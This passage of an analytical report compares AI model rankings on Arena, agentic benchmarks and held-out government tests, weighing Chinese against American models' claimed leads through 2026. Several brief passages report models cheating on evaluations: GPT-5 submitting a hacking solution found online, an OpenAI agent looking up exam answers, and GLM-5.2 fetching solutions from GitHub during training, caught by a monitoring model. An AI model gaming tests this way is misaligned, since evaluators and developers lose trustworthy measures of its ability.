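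On 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). That rank probably makes it look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that the differences between models were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses benchmark results instead of votes, places the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time. Its score is the same as that of DeepSeek's V3, which was over three months older. Maverick was a respectable model, but neither rank is close to second place.

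The case is the clearest evidence that a company can gain many places by tuning a model for voters. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from emojis and a chatty tone, because they could not examine the experimental model's weights and it may have differed in other ways. Voters who wanted a pleasant conversation may have had good reason to prefer the more expressive model, but their votes are little help to a company choosing a model to write software.

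Arena tightened its rules in response. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows a listing before general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The public must be able to use that model within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the public version.

### Picking the best of many variants

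Meta had tested many versions on Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 anonymous models from Meta in March 2025 and 10 from Google between January and March. The paper alleges that Arena let a few favored companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result.

This practice raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error that depends on which votes came in, and the highest of several measurements probably has a lucky error. If n variants have the same true score μ, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then:

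expected best score = μ + cσ

The factor c grows slowly with n. A model with about 3,000 votes typically has an error range of ±11 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 5.6.

| Variants tested | c | Expected gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It also says the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive after release, because luck in the first votes does not carry over to later ones. Until then, 11 points can change the order considerably, and would have lifted Kimi K3 from 12th place to fifth in September 2026.

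Singh and colleagues suggest a much larger effect. Their summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, although the accompanying text gives about 50 points from 20. Under the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65. That is far more than the noise in the votes, so the variants would have to actually differ in how much people like them. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

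Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The tests show that a company could move up several places by choosing the higher score, but they do not establish that either version was better, because the error ranges overlap in both pairs. LMArena pointed out this overlap for the identical copies.

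The deeper disagreement is about variants that voters really prefer, because more votes will not remove their advantage. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers end up fitting their models to Arena instead of improving them in general. Meta's Maverick supports their concern, since the version that did well with voters was not the one Meta released.

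Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter variants if there was capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option.

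Private testing seems to have favored large companies over small ones more than it favored leaders over followers. Meta and Amazon, which were among its heaviest users, were followers themselves.

Access to data probably helped the leaders more. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of questions voters ask. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a training set from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 requests, so LMArena disputes that the result is evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues counter that Arena-Hard results correlate closely with Arena's. The experiment makes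 an advantage plausible but does not measure its size with real voters.

Arena's 2026 rules still allow developers to test multiple variants, but a score from anonymous tests is now preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. This should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, but developers can still choose the variant that best suits voters' taste.

### Video and images

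Chinese models have come close to first place in the overall text ranking but have not taken it. Kimi K3 entered the top ten in ninth place in July 2026, according to IT之家, and was first in the separate ranking for front-end coding. By 22 November it had fallen to 22nd overall because rivals had released better models, though its score of 1488 had hardly changed. It was still the highest Chinese entry, according to IT之家, 39 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Tunguz (2026) concluded in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* in July that open-weight models kept catching up on Arena but "have not materially led".

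Chinese companies did lead in video, by much wider margins than Grok 3 had in text. Arena runs a similar contest in which visitors compare two short videos made from the same written request. The table shows that ranking from LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) to December 2026. The June scores come from Agentpedia (2026), a site for software developers.

| Date | First place | Best Chinese model |
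|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Google, 1383 | Alibaba, 7th, 1290 |
| 6 March 2026 | Google, 1381 | Alibaba, 8th, 1347 |
| 12 May 2026 | ByteDance, 1457 | ByteDance, 1st, 1457 |
| 10 June 2026 | Google, 1527 (preliminary) | ByteDance, 2nd, 1466 |
| 1 December 2026 | Google, 1541 | Kuaishou, 4th, 1505 |

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, led Arena's text-to-video ranking in May with Seedance 2.0. The model was 85 points ahead of Google's best, which gives it an expected win rate of 62% against Google's model. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 was second. The two companies also held the top two places in the image-to-video ranking, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. xAI had led the image-to-video ranking in March, narrowly ahead of Google, Aigazine reported.

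ByteDance's lead in text-to-video lasted less than 96 days. Google was still first on 6 March and had regained first place with Gemini Omni Flash by 10 June (Arena, 2026). On 1 December, Arena ranked three models from that family first to third and Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 fourth.

Artificial Analysis runs its own blind votes on video, which rank the two Chinese models in the reverse order. On 8 April 2026, HappyHorse had 1355 points for videos without sound and Seedance had 1273, according to *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026). Chinese companies held the top five places. Nobody had publicly confirmed who made HappyHorse, although Yicai Global (2026) reported two days later that it might be Alibaba's. Reka, an AI company that publishes a summary of the rankings, still listed it first in mid-May, with 1368 points. HappyHorse therefore led for at least five weeks. But its developer had not yet opened it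 to outside programmers, so it was not clearly part of the public frontier during that time.

For videos with sound, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had Seedance and HappyHorse tied at 1211 that spring, 117 points ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. Voters on the two sites differed on which Chinese model was better, but on both sites they rated the pair far above the American models. That agreement makes the lead more credible than a narrow first place on one site would be.

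Seedance held its lead longer in turning pictures into video with sound. In August 2026, five months after its release, it still ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1191 points. MiniMax H3, an open-weight Chinese model, was statistically tied with it at 1184, and Gemini Omni Flash had 1182.

There is less evidence of Chinese leads in still images. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the German company Black Forest Labs held the top six places in Arena's text-to-image ranking, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). xAI's best entry was 74 points behind OpenAI's.

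The video leads lasted longer than Grok 3's two weeks in text, probably because the margins were larger and the American companies were slower to respond. Google's best text-to-video score was 1381 in March and 1372 in May, which suggests it had released nothing much better in between. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes OpenAI as retreating from the field.

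## Leads on agentic benchmarks, from Manus to GLM-5.2

The video makers led in a field where the American labs had been slow to respond, but agents were more contested. By early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all building systems that could search the web, run code and finish long tasks unaided. METR and CAISI found DeepSeek's models especially weak at this kind of work. Moonshot and Z.ai nevertheless reported first places on several agentic benchmarks between November 2025 and June 2026. Most of their margins were smaller than the differences a change in test conditions can cause.

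### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | The agent's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Find facts that are hard to locate on the web | Share of right answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | Answer expert-level questions using search, a browser and Python | Share of right answers |
| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | Repair real faults in existing software | Share of repairs that pass the tests |
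| GDPval-AA | Produce office work such as presentations and analyses | Rating from AI judges' comparisons |
| PostTrainBench | Train small language models to do better on a given test | Weighted average of the trained models' results |

The harness can change how models rank on such tests. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in two harnesses. In OpenAI's own Codex CLI, it scored about 20% and came fifth. In the open-source OpenCode, it scored 7.7% and came 19th, barely above the 7.5% that the small models scored before any agent had trained them. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Anthropic's harness. Most of the Chinese models in the comparison ran only in OpenCode, so the harness may account for part of their low scores.

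Tools sometimes let an agent look up the answer. CAISI caught GPT-5 submitting a solution to a hacking exercise that it had found in an online write-up. Software repair benchmarks have the same weakness because they use old bugs whose fixes are often public. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, warns that an agent can also search a project's change history. SWE-bench Pro has some private tasks that avoid this problem, but most advertised scores give little information about performance on those tasks.

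Using more compute per question also raises scores. The agent that OpenAI launched in July 2025 scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with one attempt per question. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the same model scored 44.4% when the company ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the one in which the model was most confident.

### Manus

On 6 March 2025 the Chinese startup Monica launched Manus, an agent that could plan a trip or build a web page of stock analysis from a short request. Monica reported that Manus beat OpenAI's deep research tool at all three difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), outsiders could hardly check this, because Monica had disclosed little about the system and admitted users only by invitation.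 Monica's chart also started at 30% instead of zero, which made the lead look larger.

Within days, a user obtained some of Manus's code and found that the system ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with 29 tools and an open-source program for controlling a browser. Monica's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, confirmed that Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Monica had trained further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been one of the leading public models in July 2024, so it was at least seven months old by then.

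ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) asked whether "a wrapper", a product built around another company's model, had just beaten OpenAI and Anthropic. If the GAIA scores were right, Monica had made a better harness for those tasks than OpenAI had, with separate agents for planning, knowledge and execution. That is an achievement in product design, and it shows how much an older model can do with good tools. But it is not evidence that a Chinese lab could train a model as good as Claude, since Monica's lead depended on another company's model, which any competitor could also pay to use.

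### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot had a stronger claim eight months later because it had trained its own model. On 6 November 2025 it released Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model with downloadable weights and about 32 billion parameters active for each token. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* explains that the model built on Kimi K2, a July model that Moonshot had tuned for tool use but not for reasoning.

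K2 Thinking reasons between tool calls, using each result to decide what to do next. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model can make 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls without human help. In one example, it solved a doctoral-level mathematics problem in 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use.

Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, recorded the six comparisons in Moonshot's launch chart:

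| Benchmark | K2 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 44.9% | 32.0% | 41.7% |
| BrowseComp | 60.2% | 24.1% | 54.9% |
| Seal-0 (finding recent information) | 56.3% | 53.4% | 51.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 61.1% | 68.0% | 55.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 83.1% | 64.0% | 87.0% |

K2 Thinking came first in research and search, while Claude led in software repair and GPT-5 in programming puzzles.

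K2 Thinking cannot read images, so Moonshot itself ran GPT-5 on the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 scored 41.7% on these, compared with OpenAI's official 35.2% on the full exam. This was a fairer comparison than using the official figure, which would have tripled K2 Thinking's lead.

But the lead was also small compared with the effect of leaked answers. Hugging Face, where many developers publish models and data, may contain answers to the exam, so Moonshot blocked it during the test. With the site unblocked, K2 Thinking scored 51.3%, a gain of 6.4 points, which is twice its lead over GPT-5. In July, OpenAI had instead blocked the sites where it had seen its agent cheat and used a second model to look for suspicious pages. Scores from two companies on this test therefore depend partly on how thoroughly each one kept the answers out.

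K2 Thinking's claim to a record on BrowseComp was weaker. It beat GPT-5 by 5.3 points, but ChatGPT agent had scored 68.9% on 17 July, sixteen weeks earlier, and OpenAI was already selling it to subscribers. A developer choosing a model to build on might reasonably compare K2 Thinking with GPT-5, since ChatGPT agent is a finished product with its own tools, but K2 Thinking was still 8.7 points short of the best result available to the public.

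### Independent results for K2 Thinking

Artificial Analysis tested the model within a day. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gives it 67 on the Intelligence Index, the highest score for any open-weight model at the time. GPT-5 scored 68, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article, however, attributes both scores to the narrower Agentic Index. The two models were nearly level on the Intelligence Index as it then stood, but eight of its ten tests were exams, programming problems or other tasks that did not involve long use of tools.

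K2 Thinking did rank first on one agentic benchmark in independent testing. It scored 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model plays a customer service agent for a phone company. That was the highest result Artificial Analysis had measured. The next best models, GPT-5 Codex and China's MiniMax-M2, scored 87%. This is better evidence of a lead than anything in Moonshot's chart, because an outside body ran all the models. But K2 Thinking came sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard, where models work through a computer's command line, and seventh on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

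It also used 140 million tokens to complete the index, about twice as many as GPT-5. The run still cost less, at $356 compared with $913 for GPT-5, because Moonshot's prices were low. On Moonshot's cheaper service, the model produced only about eight tokens a second, so long tasks would have been slow.

### CAISI's retest

CAISI tested K2 Thinking that same month and published its results on 12 December. It measured 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 71.3% Moonshot had reported. GPT-5 also scored lower in CAISI's tests, at 63.0% compared with its official 74.9%.

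Moonshot had tested software repair with its own version of SWE-agent, an academic harness. It limited how much text the tools could return and rewrote the instructions to suit the task. Moonshot took GPT-5's score from OpenAI's published results, so each figure in its chart came from a setup chosen by the model's maker. CAISI (2026) attributes its own lower scores on this benchmark mainly to differences in instructions, harness and token budget.

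A simplified formula shows why only scores from one harness can be compared:

score = m + h + f

Here m is the strength of the model, h is the help that the harness and budget give to any model, and f is how well this particular model suits this particular harness. When two models run in the same harness, h is the same for both and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. When they run in different harnesses, the difference between the scores includes the difference between the harnesses. The four possible comparisons give very different answers:

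| Source of K2 Thinking's score | Source of GPT-5's score | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | CAISI | 56.2% | 63.0% | −6.8 |
| Moonshot | OpenAI | 71.3% | 74.9% | −3.6 |
| Moonshot | CAISI | 71.3% | 63.0% | +8.3 |
| CAISI | OpenAI | 56.2% | 74.9% | −18.7 |

Taking one number from each side could put K2 Thinking eight points ahead of GPT-5 or almost nineteen behind. Only the first row removes h.

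It does not remove f, however, and CAISI's setup may have suited GPT-5 better. Moonshot let K2 Thinking take up to 300 steps in its search tests, with 24,000 tokens of reasoning per step, or 7.2 million in all. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it capped software repairs at 500,000 tokens, weighted by type. A similar cap in 2025 would have hurt K2 Thinking more than GPT-5, because K2 Thinking writes much more. The makers' own figures, which also show K2 Thinking behind, are therefore still of some use to customers who will run each model in the setup its maker recommends.

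CAISI found larger gaps in cybersecurity. K2 Thinking solved 40.0% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The two were much closer on exams. K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on graduate-level science questions, three points below GPT-5, and came first on one 2025 mathematics competition with 93.1%. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It is surprising that a model promoted by its maker as an agent trailed further in hacking than on exams. This suggests that skill at searching the web or following a customer service procedure does not automatically carry over to other work with tools.

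Rank and colleagues found little sign of broader agentic strength either. Models that K2 Thinking trained averaged 7.2%, slightly below the 7.5% they had scored before training. K2 Thinking ran in the OpenCode harness. Models trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max in the same harness did almost as badly, but those trained by Claude Opus 4.5 reached 17.3%.

### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, came out in late January 2026 and could also read images and video. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports that the model scored 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 45.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Anthropic's February release of Claude Opus 4.6 probably ended that lead.

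Part of K2.5's strength came from working in parallel. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to reward the model both for creating subagents, which each handle part of a job, and for solving the problem. Asked to find the top three YouTube channels in 100 fields, for example, it created 100 subagents and collected their findings in a spreadsheet. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that subagents raised its BrowseComp score by 18.4 points and made it three to four and a half times as fast. Moonshot did not disclose how much extra computation the subagents used. That gain in score is more than three times K2 Thinking's margin over GPT-5 on the same benchmark, so comparing K2.5 and its subagents with a rival that works alone would mostly measure the value of the subagents.

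GDPval-AA, a test of office work, gives a more even comparison because every model runs in Stirrup, a harness that Artificial Analysis built, with the same access to a browser and a command line. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that K2.5 scored 1309, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro but behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a better result than its predecessor's, but on the broader Intelligence Index, K2.5 trailed all three leading companies.

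### GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6

Z.ai took first place on SWE-bench Pro on 7 April 2026, when it released GLM-5.1. *GLM-5.1* (wowhow, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that the model scored 58.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.3%. GLM-5.1 was the first open-weight model to lead this benchmark.

Z.ai designed GLM-5.1 for long sessions. Earlier models tended to make quick gains with familiar techniques and then stop improving, even with more time. The company's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* describes a model that keeps running experiments and revising its plan over hundreds of rounds. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Z.ai’s GLM-5.1 tops SWE-Bench Pro, beating major AI rivals* that it could work on one coding task for up to eight hours, although independent evaluations still found gaps in its reasoning.

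GLM-5.1's lead of 0.7 points is too small to show that it was better at repairing software, so it is fairer to say that it tied for first on this one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had gained 9.5 points on the same benchmark from a change of harness, and AI Engineer says the strongest models' error ranges overlap. GLM-5.1 ranked third when Build Fast with AI (2026), a training company's blog, considered SWE-bench Pro together with two other coding tests.

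According to wowhow, the lead lasted nine days, so it ended on 16 April. Claude Opus 4.7, which was available by 20 April, most likely took the lead next.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did not lead any overall ranking, but it came close on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) places it fourth with 54, behind models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that all scored 57. Its GDPval-AA score was 1520, which was 211 points higher than K2.5's three months earlier.

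A three-point deficit across ten tests is stronger evidence of near parity than a 0.7-point lead on one, but the near parity did not last either. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored 60 on the same index, doubling the gap to six points. On 26 April, K2.6 ranked sixth in Arena's web development ranking, where voters preferred GLM-5.1 to it by a few points.

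### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model could take in a million tokens at once, five times as many as GLM-5.1, and was trained on long tasks such as research, complex debugging and making software run faster. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with group relative policy optimization, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, which compares each attempt at a task with the average for a group of attempts. GLM-5.2's attempts ran so long that Z.ai cut them into pieces, which made this average hard to compute, so the company went back to training a second model to judge each attempt.

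GLM-5.2 also cheated more during training than its predecessor, for instance by fetching solutions from GitHub. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Z.ai used rules to flag suspect actions and a language model to judge them. When the language model confirmed that an action was cheating, the system gave GLM-5.2 dummy data and let training continue.

The model's best-known first place came on PostTrainBench. In each run, an agent gets a small language model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. It has to find training data, write the training program and submit an improved model. The test pairs four small models with seven targets, for 28 combinations. Rank and colleagues describe a typical run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach one of the small models to write Python functions. Its first attempt used about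 203,000 examples and ran out of time. The agent cut the number to 20,000, fixed a software error and trained again with 30,000, and the small model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

Agents may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. If an AI judge finds that one has done so, the run gets only the untrained model's score. The seven results then go into a weighted average, in which the weight of each target is proportional to:

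1 / (I − B)

I is the score of the official version of the small models, which their makers had trained to follow instructions, and B is the score before that training. Targets on which the training raised scores less therefore count for more. On competition mathematics, it raised the score from 1.7% to 29.2%. On function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software, it raised the score from 1.5% to 85.0%. Mathematics gets about 23% of the total weight and function calling about 7%, so a ten-point gain raises the average by 2.3 points in mathematics but only 0.7 in function calling.

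*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3% for GLM-5.2, 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. When Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times each in March, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points. GLM-5.2's 0.2-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is smaller than the lowest of those deviations.

Z.ai's own launch figures did not clearly favor its model either. The Decoder reported that they showed GLM-5.2 beating GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on this test but usually finishing just behind Opus 4.8 on long tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are best treated as level. Z.ai had still made a lot of progress, since its GLM-5 had scored only 13.9% in March, when the best agent scored 23.2%. Some of the rise may be due to a better harness. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that improved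 results on PostTrainBench by giving agents a more structured way to plan, prepare data and keep records.

First place on this benchmark is also a poor guide to general strength. Fable 5 trailed both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on it, but a week earlier it had entered the Intelligence Index nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, behind Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55.

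GLM-5.2 matched one leading company's model, GPT-5.5, on a test of office work. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that it scored 1524 on a new version of GDPval-AA, compared with 1514 for GPT-5.5. This version sets human performance at 1000, uses a changing panel of AI judges and allows 250 turns per task instead of 100. On AA-Briefcase, a related test of business documents, GLM-5.2 came third with 1266, behind Fable 5 with 1587 and Opus 4.8 with 1356. If these ratings work like Arena's, the judges would be expected to prefer Fable 5's documents to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time.

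The day before GLM-5.2 came out, the US government restricted Fable 5, the best American model, to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to it for a short time. GLM-5.2 was second to Fable 5 in Arena's web development ranking, so it became the highest-rated model there that customers could use. Its lead was due partly to Z.ai's engineering and partly to the US restriction.

OpenAI had probably moved ahead on PostTrainBench by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 30.8% when training Qwen3-4B, one of the test's four small models. Opus 4.8 had been level with GLM-5.2 in June, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably better than both.

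## What held-out tests showed

Z.ai and Moonshot won most of their first places on public benchmarks, whose questions any lab can download and study. A high score on them may reflect general skill, memorized questions or practice on very similar ones. Held-out tests keep the questions or answers private, which makes memorization unlikely and targeted practice harder. On the held-out tests of 2026, the followers' models were usually further behind than on public ones. The best-documented case is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked two months behind the leaders by DeepSeek's figures and eight months behind by the US government's.

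### Contamination and tuning

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. This can happen by accident, since labs train on much of the public web and their filters miss paraphrases.

A lab can tune to a benchmark without any leaked questions by studying the kinds of tasks in it, building many similar practice tasks and training its model on them. Researchers also call this hill-climbing or "benchmaxxing". Cloutier and colleagues consider it easy to do for any public benchmark. The model does get better at such tasks, so the score misleads only when people take it as a measure of something broader. A lab may even tune by accident, because tasks that a program can check are the easiest both to train on and to turn into benchmarks.

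A held-out test prevents most contamination but only some tuning, because a lab can often guess what kind of task is on it. Private questions may also leak more to the leaders than to the followers, because an evaluator has to send them to the maker's servers to test a closed model but can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Evaluators who run an open-weight model through an outside host instead risk lower scores from poor hosting. Either problem would make the followers look further behind on private tests than they are, so a wider gap there does not prove that they tuned their models more than the leaders did.

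### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights on 24 April 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the company claimed that V4 rivaled the best closed American systems on major benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI ran a separate evaluation and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

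The table shows CAISI's results for V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day before V4 Pro.

| Field | Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
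| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS mock AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three tests and by no more than seven on the other six. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience.

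CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. The model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and "semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated the full score.

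V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, and 34 behind on PortBench, the private one. Contamination or tuning would produce that pattern, but OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same one, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. It also matched V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking exercises. A simpler explanation is that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates very good models from fairly good ones, whoever makes them. CTF-Archive also weakens the case that V4 Pro did worse only because tests were private, since CAISI later described it as a public benchmark. However, it was one of the tests DeepSeek had not included in its own report.

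V4 Pro was good value. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared prices.

### Turning nine tests into one number

To estimate a general level, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory for exams, where it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

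p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The curve that relates ability and difficulty to the chance of success is the same one Arena uses for votes, with a task in place of the opposing model. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks on which V4 Pro was not tested.

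The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, δ is the same for both, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro a score of 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference of 460 points corresponds to an odds ratio of:

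10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1

Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. Its odds are 1, so V4 Pro's odds are 1/14.1, or 0.071. Dividing 0.071 by 1.071 turns the odds back into a probability of about 7%. The same calculation for easier and harder tasks gives:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving the task | V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

A large difference in ability can look small on an easy test. The mathematics tests were easy for all these models, so V4 Pro's near tie is weak evidence that it was equally good at harder mathematics.

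The 7% applies to a task of one difficulty, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If GPT-5.5 solved half the tasks in a benchmark 99.9% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, it would score 75%, and V4 Pro would score about 53%. This is why the gaps in CAISI's results are much smaller than one might expect from the 7%.

The formula also assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything by the same factor. V4 Pro fits this assumption poorly because it nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking. Its score of 800 combines these uneven results, and the 28-point margin does not account for how the score could change if different subjects were chosen.

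### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Some critics objected that nobody outside the government could check PortBench. They suggested that the US government had merely found American models to be the best on tests that only it could run. Secrecy makes a held-out test useful, but it also requires trust, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of PortBench. However, the finding doesn't depend on PortBench, because V4 Pro was about as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation wrote.

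The choice of subjects is a more serious problem. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, regardless of how many tests it had. Among the nine tests in the table, the three with wide gaps therefore carry half the weight, while the three in mathematics carry a fifth. On a simple average of the five fields, GPT-5.5 scores 83% and V4 Pro 63%, a difference of 20 points. Without cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, the difference falls to nine points. The tests also leave out much of what people use these models for, such as writing and office work.

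CAISI answers that it committed to its tests in advance. That kept it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it does not show that the tests represent AI work fairly. CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that hacking and software were DeepSeek's weakest areas.

CAISI is also a US government body judging a rival country's technology, and it evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to. An evaluator with a preferred outcome could skew the results without falsifying anything, by looking harder for bugs that hurt one side's models than for bugs that hurt the other's.

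To guard against such errors, CAISI ran V4 Pro on processors it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was working properly when it answered questions. It is weaker evidence that the model was working properly on PortBench and the hacking exercises, where it used tools in CAISI's simple harness and was limited to one million tokens, weighted by type. All models had the same limits, but they may have suited some models better than others, as may also have happened when CAISI retested Kimi K2 Thinking.

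A second case makes the pattern less likely to be an accident. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) cites Z.ai's claim that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. It did no better than V4 Pro there, but slightly beat it on SWE-bench Verified. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

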